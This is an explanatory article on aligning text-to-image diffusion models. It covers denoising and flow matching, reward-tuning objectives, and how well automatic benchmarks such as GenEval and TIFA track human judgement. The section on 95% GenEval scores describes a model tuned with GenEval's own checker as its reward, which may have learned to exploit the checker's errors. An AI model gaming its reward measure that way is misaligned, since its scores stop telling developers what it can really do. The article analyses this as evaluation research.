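# Aligning text-to-image diffusion models with user intent and safety standards

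## How text-to-image diffusion models work and how they go wrong

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until an image remains. Stable Diffusion and FLUX are well-known examples. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the internet, from which the models learn what images with a given caption tend to look like.

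People who use or run these models also want images to match the user's intent and respect safety standards. Intent is what the person wants the image to show, which the prompt states only incompletely. Safety standards are the rules that law, a provider or a deployer sets about what a generator may produce. Alignment is researchers' term for adding these properties to a trained model.

### From a prompt to a picture

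*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the kind of model that Stable Diffusion follows. In such a model, a network called a text encoder splits the prompt into words or pieces of words and outputs a list of vectors called embeddings. The rest of the system receives these embeddings but not the prompt itself. If the prompt is "three red cups on a blue table" and the embeddings do not link "red" to the cups and "blue" to the table, later stages cannot go back to the prompt to find out which color belongs to which object.

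The picture begins as a grid of random numbers, much smaller than the final image. Each new grid leads to a different picture, which is why the same prompt can give three cups on one attempt and four on the next. Rombach and colleagues noticed that most of the information in a digital image describes detail too fine for people to perceive. Earlier diffusion models used a great deal of computation on this detail, and training the strongest ones took 150 to 1,000 days of GPU time. To reduce the computation, Rombach and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, which has an encoder network that compresses images and a decoder network that restores them. The compressed form is the latent, and the set of possible latents is the latent space. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid.

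To denoise the latent, the network takes in the noisy latent, the step number and the embeddings, and predicts which part of the latent is noise. The prompt influences this prediction through cross-attention, which compares each position in the latent with every embedding and gives that position a mixture weighted by similarity. A patch that is turning into a cup can therefore draw on "red" and "cups". A sampling routine removes a little of the predicted noise and calls the network again, repeating this from a few dozen to a thousand times. Broad layout tends to appear in the early steps and texture in the late ones. Finally, the decoder converts the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

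Stable Diffusion 3 changed how text enters the image network. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) argued that feeding the network a fixed text representation is not ideal. Their model puts text and image pieces into one sequence for attention, with separate weights for each, so that information flows both ways between text and image. The pretrained text encoders stay frozen.

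### How the network learns to remove noise

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. It begins by destroying images. Write x_0 for a training image (or its latent). At each step t of this forward process, the procedure shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

q(x_t | x_{t−1}) = N( √(1−β_t) · x_{t−1}, β_t · I )

Here β_t is the variance of the added noise, which Ho and colleagues raised from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, and I means that every coordinate gets its own independent noise. Because Gaussian noise adds up neatly, one can jump straight to any step:

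x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t is the product of all the factors (1−β) up to step t. It starts near 1, where the image is almost intact, and ends near 0, where almost nothing but noise is left.

Training picks an image, a step and a noise sample at random, mixes them by this formula, and asks the network ε_θ to recover the noise. With the caption c added as an input, as Rombach and colleagues did, the loss is

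L = E[ ‖ ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c) ‖² ]

that is, the average squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise. Generation runs the process backwards. With α_t = 1−β_t, each step computes

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · ( x_t − ((1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t, c) ) + σ_t · z

where z is a small dose of fresh noise, scaled by σ_t and left out at the last step.

Training with the simple loss above only roughly maximizes likelihood, though accounts of diffusion models often describe it as maximum likelihood training. Ho and colleagues also tried training with the exact bound on likelihood, on a standard set of small images. This gave a slightly better likelihood score but clearly worse images, with an FID of 13.51 against 3.17 for the simple loss. FID measures statistical distance from real images, so lower is better. Even without a prompt, then, a better fit to the data does not always mean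 better images.

Many newer models use flow matching instead. In the notation of Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DRM*, x_0 is again an image, but x_1 is now pure noise and t runs from 0 to 1:

x_t = (1−t) · x_0 + t · x_1

The path from image x_0 to noise x_1 is a straight line, so the velocity along it is constant, v = x_1 − x_0. The network v_θ learns to predict that velocity by minimising E[ ‖ v − v_θ(x_t, t, c) ‖² ]. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and takes small steps against the predicted velocity. If the learned paths were perfectly straight, one step would be enough. In practice, the paths of many image-noise pairs pass through the same noisy point, so the network can only predict their average velocity there, and the learned paths bend.

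Flow matching is closely related to ordinary diffusion. Esser and colleagues showed that its velocity loss can be rewritten as a noise-prediction loss with different weights on the noise levels. They also ranked 61 training formulations on image quality and match to the caption. Plain straight-line flow matching had an average rank of 5.67, behind a classic noise-prediction setup at 2.88. It achieved the best average rank, 1.54, only when they concentrated training on the middle of the path, where prediction is hardest. Researchers often call flow-matching models "diffusion models" too, as *ConceptAttention* (2025) does for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.

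### Classifier-free guidance

A model trained this way, and sampled as described, often follows its prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the caption is sometimes replaced at random by an empty one, so a single network learns to denoise both with and without a description. At generation time the sampler runs the network both ways and combines the results:

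ε̃ = (1+w) · ε_θ(x_t, c) − w · ε_θ(x_t)

The same formula is easier to read as ε_θ(x_t, c) + w · [ ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t) ]. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction, and w sets how much the sampler exaggerates it. At w = 0 there is no guidance. At w = 3 the sampler adds three times the difference to the prompt-conditioned prediction.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(x|c)/p(x) is proportional to the probability of caption c given image x, so guidance approximately favours images from which one could easily guess the caption. Ho and Salimans point out that this is only an analogy, since a real network's outputs need not correspond to any classifier. In their experiments, which used object categories rather than full sentences, stronger guidance improved individual images but reduced variety. In the cup example, a high w would probably give redder, more obvious cups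 in pictures that resemble one another. Guidance is therefore already a deliberate departure from imitating the data, and it amplifies whatever the network associates with the prompt, including wrong associations.

### Which current generators work this way

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are flow models, and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 used diffusion. The designs of most leading products of late 2026 are not public. In March 2025 OpenAI (2025) described the image generator inside GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece, with each piece conditioned on the earlier ones. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, repeated a guess that a diffusion stage then finishes the picture, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. OpenAI declined to say whether the successor, Images 2.0, uses diffusion, autoregression or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model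 reasons before it draws* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also leaves the question open. *Google’s Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* notes that Google has not disclosed the architecture of Nano Banana Pro.

Academic safety research provides solid evidence about the models it studies but weaker evidence about the products most people use. Researchers need models whose weights they can download and change, and much of the safety work uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022. Arena (2026) ranks generators by blind votes between images, and on 29 November 2026 two OpenAI models led its art category. The later Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large ranked 83rd of 88, and a version of FLUX.1 ranked 85th.

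### Why imitation secures neither intent nor safety

A perfectly trained model would draw from exactly the distribution of images that carry a given caption in the training data. People who write captions leave things out, so some pictures captioned "red cups on a table" would also show a green cup, or a person holding one of the cups. The model would produce such pictures as often as they occur with that caption. It would also produce violent or sexual images as often as they occur with similar captions, because the loss does not distinguish images that a provider would prohibit from any others.

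Imperfect training adds a second problem. The loss averages errors over the whole latent, without giving the number of cups priority over the grain of the table. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, attribute wrong counts and colours to this kind of training, which optimises the model for likelihood rather than faithfulness to the prompt, and say that rare or complex requests suffer most. Their explanation is plausible, but they do not test it, and a lower loss does still go with better prompt following. Esser and colleagues found that models with a lower loss on held-out data also did better on prompt-following tests and in human ratings. The improvement isn't enough, though, and the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 went on to tune their large models on human preferences, as Liu, Shao and colleagues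 (2024) recount in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*.

The resulting failures come in three kinds, which are worth keeping apart because they call for different remedies.

**The image departs from the prompt.** The user asks for three red cups and gets four, or a red table. No one is harmed, and both the user and the provider want it fixed. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026), a comparison by the image company Everypixel with thirteen professional evaluators, reports that such obvious errors are getting rarer among the best generators. This is a vendor's impression, not a measured error rate.

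**Models can produce harmful content that the user didn't ask for.** An innocent request for a portrait can produce a nude, and requests for "a criminal" can keep producing faces of one ethnic group. Lamba and colleagues say that models learn both explicit imagery and stereotypes from their training data and may produce them unprompted, but they give no figures for how often this happens. These outputs, too, go against both the user's wishes and the provider's rules.

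**Harmful content appears because the model follows a prompt that asks for it.** All else being equal, a generator that gets better at following prompts also gets better at producing harmful images on request. Providers therefore rely partly on checks outside the image model. OpenAI tested the whole ChatGPT Images 2.5 system with prompts written to elicit prohibited images. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the system's two models, 1.09% of these prompts still produced a prohibited image that the checks would have let through. Because the prompts were adversarial, this figure is not a rate for ordinary use. It is also weak evidence of how a bare diffusion model would behave, since the system's design is undisclosed and its safeguards were on.

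Work on the first kind of failure can therefore make the third kind worse. A crude fix for the third kind, such as refusing any prompt that mentions skin, brings back the first for people with legitimate requests.

### The objective that later methods share

If imitation is not enough, the natural step is to add a score for what people want and train the model to raise it. Most of the training methods that do this start from one objective, which Liu and colleagues give in essentially this form:

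maximise E[ r(c, x) ] − β · KL( p_θ ‖ p_ref )

- c is a prompt, drawn from some collection of prompts, and x is an image that the model generates for it.
- r(c, x) is the reward, a number that says how good image x is for prompt c. It usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgements.
- E[ ] is the average over prompts and over the images generated for them.
- p_θ is the model being tuned, seen as a probability distribution over images for each prompt, and θ stands for its adjustable weights.
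- p_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before tuning.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the prompts. It is the average of log( p_θ(x|c) / p_ref(x|c) ) over images from the tuned model: zero when the two models agree, and larger the more the tuned model favours images that the original rarely made.
- β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the original.

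The KL term is included because the reward only approximates what people want. The original model has learned a great deal about what pictures look like, and training it to maximize the reward alone could erase some of that knowledge.

For a fixed prompt, the ideal tuned model multiplies the original probability of each image by exp( r(c, x)/β ) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the original model draws exactly three cups 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for three cups and 0 otherwise. The ideal tuned model then gets the count right about 40% of the time with β = 1 and about 93% with β = 0.25. Images that the original model would never produce keep a probability of zero whatever the reward, so the method does not teach the model new subjects.

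The same arithmetic shows that a finite penalty can make prohibited images rarer but can't rule them out. Suppose 1% of the original model's images for some prompt are prohibited, and the reward is −1 for those and 0 for the rest. With β = 0.25, the share falls to about one in 5,400. That is a large improvement, but a service that makes millions of images would still produce prohibited ones. The objective also needs a single number for r. When a user asks for something prohibited, fidelity to the prompt raises r and safety lowers it, so whoever designs the reward has to decide which counts for more.

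In diffusion models, the probability p_θ(x|c) of a finished image is hard to compute because many denoising paths could lead to it. Lamba and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both describe a common workaround, which is to treat generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the current noisy latent, the action is the next, slightly cleaner latent, and the probability of each step is easy to write down. In the basic version, the model receives a reward only once the image is complete. If the prompt asks for three cups and the image has four, the low score doesn't show which of the many steps produced the extra cup.

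## Measuring whether an image matches the request

Tuning a model on a reward and comparing two models both require a score for how well each image fits its prompt. People can assign these scores, but that is slow and expensive for thousands of images, so researchers usually use other models to score them. Separate measures assess whether an image is permitted. One is attack success rate, the share of prompts designed to elicit prohibited images that actually produce them.

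### FID compares whole collections of images

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID, short for Fréchet Inception Distance, for an older family of generators. The procedure passes real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records the numbers in one of its last layers. For each collection it computes the mean μ of these numbers and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. Then

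FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2} )

where r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The first term compares the average images and the second compares the spread.

The formula for FID does not include the prompt. If someone shuffled the generated images so that a request for cups returned a giraffe, FID would stay the same.

FID is also an unreliable guide to the quality of single images. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Extra denoising steps and stronger guidance each raised the images' scores on ImageReward, a model trained on human ratings, but made FID worse. Lee and Kim split the distance into directions and found that a single direction, from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one subject, accounted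 for two-thirds of the increase from extra steps. COCO photographs tend to be cluttered, so generating cleaner compositions increases the distance.

### CLIPScore gives one similarity score

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, built their measure on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. One network turns an image into a vector v, the other turns a text into a vector c, and training pushes the vectors of matching pairs towards the same direction. The score is

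CLIPScore = 2.5 · max( cos(c, v), 0 )

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, but in practice it ranged from about 0 to 0.4. Multiplying it by 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1.

Hessel and colleagues wanted to grade captions written for existing photographs, and the score worked well for that. When a correct caption was compared with a copy that had one noun swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the correct caption scored higher 87% of the time.

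Image generators often draw the right objects but get the relations between them wrong, and CLIPScore is poor at detecting these errors. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak et al., 2024) points out that CLIP's text encoder can act like a bag of words, confusing a horse that eats grass with grass that eats a horse. The paper tests CLIPScore on Winoground, a set of puzzles that each require matching two similar captions with two images. CLIPScore completely solved 7.8% of the puzzles, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing and 85.5% for people.

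### GenEval checks objects with a detector

*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) replaced the single similarity score with a list of checks. The benchmark has 553 short prompts built from templates, in six groups: one object, two objects, a count from two to four, a colour, a relative position, and two objects with different colours. An object detector trained on COCO finds the objects and draws a box around each. The program counts the boxes and compares their centres to decide whether one object is left of or above another. To check a colour, it cuts the object out, paints the background grey and uses CLIP to choose the colour name that fits best. An image is marked correct only if it passes every check.

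In 2023 this procedure agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 88%. CLIPScore, with the best cut-off for each group of prompts, agreed with annotators on 80%. The procedure's overall advantage over CLIPScore was small, but for counting it was 22 percentage points.

When GenEval fails an image, it also reports why, for example that it found two cups instead of three. Its mistakes are fairly predictable. Overlapping objects of one kind can merge into a single box, holes in an object can spoil the colour check, and the detector is less reliable on clip art because it was trained on photographs. Its prompt templates also leave out most of what people ask for, including actions, materials and anything outside the detector's set of labels.

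### TIFA and VQAScore ask questions about the image

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, avoided the fixed list of objects. A language model reads the prompt, picks out its elements and writes two questions about each, one with the answer "yes" and one with the element itself as the answer. A second language model filters out faulty questions. A visual question-answering (VQA) model then looks at the image and answers the rest, and the score is the share of answers that match the expected ones:

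TIFA = (1/N) · Σ 1[ answer_i = expected answer_i ]

Take the prompt "three red cups on a blue table" and an image of two red cups on a blue table. If every question survives the filter and the VQA model sees the picture correctly, the marking looks like this:

| Element | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| cups | Are there cups? What is on the table? | 2 of 2 |
| three | Are there three cups? How many cups are there? | 0 of 2 |
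| red | Are the cups red? What colour are the cups? | 2 of 2 |
| table | Is there a table? What are the cups standing on? | 2 of 2 |
| blue | Is the table blue? What colour is the table? | 2 of 2 |
| on | Are the cups on the table? Are they on or under the table? | 2 of 2 |

The image scores 10/12, or 0.83. A GenEval-style all-or-nothing check would give it 0. Someone who needs a picture of three cups will probably prefer the all-or-nothing score, but a researcher who wants to know what the model can't do learns more from the table.

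TIFA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. A correlation of 1 would mean that the metric and the human raters ranked the images in the same order. Researchers also use TIFA to check how much prompt-following a model loses in safety training.

Splitting a prompt into questions can go wrong when the parts depend on each other. Lin and colleagues give the example of one person talking happily on the phone while another sits angrily. A related method turned this into questions such as "is the someone happy?", which nobody can answer without knowing which person is meant. Their alternative, VQAScore, puts the whole prompt into one question and reads off the probability that the VQA model assigns to "Yes":

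VQAScore = P( "Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{prompt}'? Please answer yes or no." )

This keeps the sentence intact, but the two-cup image would get a single score, with no indication that the count was the problem.

Question-answering measures may also be less of an improvement than their correlations suggest. Saxon et al. (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, tested several of these measures, including TIFA, on hard errors that generators had made naturally, and the measures did not significantly outperform CLIPScore.

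### Broader test suites

Later benchmarks mostly use a wider range of prompts. T2I-CompBench (2023) covers attributes such as colour, shape and texture, as well as relations between objects, and scores them with a mix of specialised models. A language model wrote some of its prompts, and not all of them describe something visible. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites one about the rich flavours of an aged wine.

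*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 600 prompts in English and Chinese, each in a short and a long form. Each prompt has one to ten explicit test points, drawn from 27 narrow skills such as hand actions or facial expressions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose model, checks the image against each point. The best generators did well on style and world knowledge but consistently struggled with logical relations such as cause and contrast.

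*WISE* (2025) tests whether a generator can apply knowledge that the prompt only implies. For example, a prompt might ask for a plant after a month without water, and the model must infer that the plant should be brown and limp. A judge model gives each image 0 to 2 points each for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. According to Kamath and colleagues, this judge is GPT-4o. That makes results hard to reproduce, because OpenAI can change or withdraw the model.

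### Blind votes

Arena, the ranking site, leaves the judgement to people. A user enters a prompt, sees two images from unnamed models and picks one. Rankings of this kind usually convert the votes into ratings R such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / ( 1 + 10^{(R_B − R_A)/400} )

On this scale, a model that leads by 100 points should win about 64% of the time. Voting requires no detector or question list, and it can cover new models as long as people keep voting. But a vote combines accuracy with other qualities, such as beauty. When the prompt asks for three cups, a voter may prefer a beautiful picture of two to a dull picture of three, and one image can win even if both are wrong. A high rating therefore shows that people prefer a model's images to those of its rivals, but the model may still often miscount.

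### GenEval's scores have drifted from human judgement

Since 2023, developers of many prominent models have used GenEval as a main test, often to report gains of two or three points. Kamath and colleagues checked whether the scores were still meaningful. They collected 23,226 human judgements of GenEval images from eight generators, with three people judging each image. They also built GenEval 2, which has 800 harder prompts with counts up to seven, verbs such as "chasing", and three to ten elements per prompt. The table gives results for six of the generators. Five are diffusion models, and the last, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, is a Google product of undisclosed design.

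| Generator | GenEval, automatic score | GenEval, human score | GenEval 2, human score for whole prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | 2.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 4.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 14.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 15.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 31.0% |

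The automatic score is within about three points of the human score for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. When a language model first added detail to the prompts, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini's images, so GenEval has almost no room left to show improvement.

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to newer images looking different from those on which GenEval was validated. That is probably part of the cause, but a constant error rate would produce much of the drift even if the style of the images had never changed. Suppose the checker has always been wrong about 17% of images, as the 83% agreement of 2023 suggests, and is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad ones. The two kinds of error cancel out for a generator that gets half its images right, but when a generator gets nearly all of them right, almost every error is a good image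 rejected, which lowers its score. This assumption alone predicts a score of 45% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 78% for Gemini, and its predictions are within four points of the automatic score for all six models in the table.

*EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering image composition during generation, used GPT-5.5 to re-examine 227 of its images that GenEval had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 classified 190 of them (84%) as satisfying the prompt. This audit covered only failures, so it could not find images that GenEval had wrongly passed.

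The low scores on GenEval 2 understate how well models draw individual elements, because errors add up in long prompts. Gemini drew 84.4% of the individual elements correctly. If each element succeeded independently at that rate, about 36% of the prompts would be entirely correct, which is not far above the 31% that people found. Counting, spatial relations and verbs caused the most trouble. These results are for models released by 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

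### Why 95% on GenEval does not settle the matter

Some tuned models now score far higher on GenEval than Gemini does in the table. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63% to 95%. The training used GenEval's own checker as the reward.

A model can raise such a reward by drawing the right objects more often, or by drawing them in a way that the detector reads easily, for instance well separated, seen from the front and in a photographic style. Both approaches receive the same reward. If the checker really does reject about one good image in six, an ordinary model that never made a mistake would score only about 83%. A score of 95% then implies that the tuned model has learned to avoid the checker's errors. It has probably become better at counting and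 placing objects too, but the score doesn't measure the two gains separately.

Even a legitimate score of 95% would cover only GenEval's templates. It would be little evidence that a model can draw five cups, a cup behind a jug or a dog chasing a sheep. A fair test needs different prompts and a judge that wasn't used in training. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) partly does this by scoring its results with a second VQA model from another developer.

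The same work shows how much of a small gain can be due to chance. With one image per prompt, random variation had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2-klein. Averaging four images per prompt halved the standard deviation. *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that several scores on OneIG-Bench, another broad suite, rise with the guidance scale, so a new method can appear better than its rivals because its developers ran it with stronger guidance.

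### How well newer judges agree with people

For GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues propose a scoring method called Soft-TIFA. Like TIFA, it splits the prompt into elements, but it uses only one question per element and records the probability that the VQA model assigns to the right answer. The score for the whole prompt is the geometric mean of these probabilities. The team measured agreement by AUROC, the chance that a correct image gets a higher score than an incorrect one. Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%, all with the same VQA model.

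But good ordering does not guarantee that the scores themselves are accurate. Suppose the VQA model gives 0.95 to each of the five correct elements in the two-cup image and 0.05 to the count. The geometric mean is 0.58, although a person would mark the image as wrong. Soft-TIFA's average for Gemini was 44.6%, while people accepted 31.0% of the images.

VQA models also become less reliable as new generators appear. Kamath and colleagues tested three VQA models, released between August 2024 and September 2025. VQAScore matched human judgments well for generators older than its underlying VQA model, but less well for newer ones. This agreement was measured by AUROC, which does not depend on how many images are correct, so the decline is better evidence of real drift than GenEval's falling scores. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people declined less, perhaps because small questions are easier to answer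 about unfamiliar images.

How closely automated judges agree with people depends heavily on what the user requests. *NegT2IBench* (2026), a benchmark on negation, compared the two using Kendall's τ, which is 100 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Judges that considered the whole prompt at once scored 65 to 78 on colour but only 25 to 53 on relations. Asking about each element separately closed part of the gap.

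Agreement with human ratings varies just as much for complete benchmark suites. *Thinking in Pictures* (2026), which tests prompts that require reasoning, found a correlation of 0.77 between Gemini 3.1 Flash's scores and blinded human ratings, and 0.79 for a judge from a different developer. *SANEval* (2026) had four people rate 500 images and compared their ratings with its own scores and those of GenEval and an extended version of T2I-CompBench. The raters largely agreed with each other, but all three automatic measures correlated only modestly with their ratings. SANEval and the extended T2I-CompBench also hardly agreed with each other, so the choice of benchmark could determine which of two images scores higher.

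### Intent that the prompt leaves out

FID doesn't use the prompt, and the other automatic measures described so far compare an image only with what the prompt states or implies. Suppose a café owner who needs a picture for a menu prompts a model for three red cups on a blue table. The owner probably expects clean cups, some empty space for the prices and no hands in the frame. An image that meets none of these expectations can still get full marks on GenEval, TIFA and VQAScore.

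*Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) comes closest to the problem by testing prompts that use figures of speech. If someone asks for "my brother, a bear in the morning", a picture of an actual bear would wrongly pass a TIFA-style question about whether there is a bear. The benchmark therefore checks whether the brother is visible, no actual bear appears, the scene is plausible and the meaning comes across. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* uses yes/no questions to check for visual styles that nobody requested, such as a tendency to add sunsets. Both catch errors that a check of the prompt's words would miss, but someone has to anticipate each error.

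Blind votes can reflect unstated wishes, since a voter who wrote the prompt knows what the image was for. But the vote doesn't record those wishes or separate them from a liking for bright colours. Most benchmarks could not measure unstated wishes even in principle. Templates produced the prompts in GenEval and GenEval 2, and a language model wrote those in UniGenBench++, so none of these prompts came from a person who wanted the image.

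## Captions, text encoders and prompt rewriting

Before training a generator on human preferences, developers can make it follow prompts better by changing the captions it learns from or the text encoder that processes the prompt. At generation time, they can guide the denoising process, pick the best of several images, or rewrite the prompt to add details the user left out.

### Captions written by machines

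A model can learn what "three" and "blue" look like only if captions mention number and colour. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the paper behind OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues noted that web captions usually name the main subject but omit the number of objects, their positions, their colours and any visible text. Some captions do not describe the image at all. For example, one picture of a bathtub was captioned with an advertisement for a plumbing shop.

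Betker and colleagues therefore built a captioner, a language model that also receives CLIP's encoding of the image. They fine-tuned it on a small set of long descriptions that covered background, colours, style and visible text, then ran it on their whole training set. Next, they trained three diffusion models on the same images, changing only the captions. The first model used the original captions, the second used 95% short machine-written captions, and the third used 95% detailed machine-written captions. With human-written captions as prompts, the third model reached a CLIP score of about 27.1, against 26.8 for the first. Its lead was much larger with detailed captions as prompts.

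Neither result settles how much the captions helped. CLIP often misses wrong relations between objects, so the small gain may understate the improvement. The large gain came on prompts that resembled the winning model's training captions, which gave it an advantage.

The team also varied the mix of human and machine-written captions. Results improved as the machine-written share rose, and a 65% share did so badly that they dropped it midway through training. They still kept 5% human captions, because an image generator learns the patterns in its captioner's writing. If every training caption began with "a", prompts that began differently might work less well. DALL-E 3, trained on the 95% mixture, scored 81.1% on T2I-CompBench's colour test, compared with 59.2% for DALL-E 2. DALL-E 3 also had many other improvements, so better captions explain only part of the difference.

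A captioner's mistakes also end up in the generator. Betker and colleagues' captioner was unreliable about spatial relations such as "left of" and "behind", and it invented species names for plants and birds. DALL-E 3, which was trained on its captions, was unreliable in the same areas.

Machine-written captions are now standard, and recent work tailors them to the image. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes four kinds of caption. General captions vary in length and language, text captions transcribe slides and posters, knowledge captions add background facts that the picture does not show, and structured captions list the entities and relations in a diagram. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) captioned the same image collection with five vision-language models and trained a diffusion model on each set of captions. The choice of captioner substantially changed how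 well the diffusion model followed prompts.

### How an encoder loses track of adjectives

Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder. CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, and few of its training batches contain both "a red cup on a blue table" and "a blue cup on a red table". The presence of the words "red", "blue", "cup" and "table" is therefore nearly always enough to identify the right caption, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to record which colour belongs to which noun.

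The link between a color and its object can also get lost after the encoder, in cross-attention. If a patch that is becoming a cup gives some weight to "blue", the cup may turn out blue even though the encoder kept "blue" separate from "cup".

A language model's training depends more than CLIP's on matching adjectives to the right nouns. For example, continuing "The red cup fell off the blue table. The colour of the cup was" correctly requires matching each colour to its object. Language models can also accept longer prompts. CLIP's encoder cuts a prompt off after 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Qwen-Image-2.0 accepts about 1,000. Its predecessor, Qwen-Image, used Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also takes images as input. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives as one reason for this choice that Qwen2.5-VL's representations of text and images already match each other.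 In a passage that Willison quotes in *Qwen-Image*, the report also gives Qwen2.5-VL as an example of the captioner for the training data. Using one model for both jobs is convenient, but any blind spot could affect both the captions and the interpretation of prompts.

Image models with language-model encoders can still misspell words in their pictures. DALL-E 3 often did, and Betker and colleagues suspected that the cause was its T5 encoder, which receives whole words as single tokens rather than as separate letters.

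Zeng and colleagues compared text encoders while keeping the rest of a small diffusion model fixed. T5Gemma, a recent family of language models with a separate encoder and decoder, did best overall. It beat a modern CLIP-type encoder and the decoder-only language models that many developers now prefer. Larger encoders were not reliably better.

Their most useful result came from enlarging the adapter, the small network that passes the encoder's output to the image network. On DPG-Bench, which tests long, detailed prompts, the baseline scored 84.66. Adding two more encoders raised this to 85.37, but keeping one encoder and enlarging its adapter raised it to 86.33. The larger adapter also nearly doubled the score for rendering long passages of text, from 0.211 to 0.414. Since the encoder was the same, the extra information must already have been in its embeddings, and the image network had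 not been using it. None of these tests isolates the pairing of adjectives and nouns, but they suggest that the encoder does not necessarily cause errors such as the red table.

### Steering attention and drawing several images

In 2023 Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues introduced Attend-and-Excite, a method to stop Stable Diffusion from leaving out things that the prompt names. It works on the subject words, here "cups" and "table". For each subject word s, the method looks for the image position i with the strongest attention A_s[i] to that word, and computes

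L = max_s ( 1 − max_i A_s[i] )

L is large when some subject has no strong attention anywhere. During the earlier denoising steps, the method shifts the latent slightly in the direction that lowers L, so the most neglected subject gets stronger attention before the layout settles.

This requires access to the model's internals and an extra backward pass at each of these steps, which slows generation. Someone also has to pick out the subject words. The loss has no term for number or colour, so one strongly attended cup satisfies it as well as three would.

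Any generator can be used to generate N images and keep the best, usually chosen by a scoring model. If each image is right with probability p, at least one is right with probability 1 − (1−p)^N. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 31% of GenEval 2's prompts entirely right. If it had a 31% chance on every prompt, four attempts would include a correct image 77% of the time.

In practice the chance varies by prompt. Suppose the generator succeeds 62% of the time on half of the prompts and never on the other half. The average is still 31%, but four attempts now succeed on only 49% of prompts, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%.

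The scorer's mistakes set another limit. If p is again 31% and a pass-or-fail checker correctly judges 83% of good images and 83% of bad ones, only 69% of the images it passes are correct. Generating more images does not raise that percentage, but the computation required grows in proportion to N.

### Expanding the prompt

Training on long captions makes the model worse at the short prompts that people often type. Zeng and colleagues measured this by training models on different mixtures of long and short captions. They tested each model on GenEval's short prompts, both as written and after a language model had expanded each prompt into a paragraph.

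| Long captions in training | GenEval score, short prompts | GenEval score, expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.73 |

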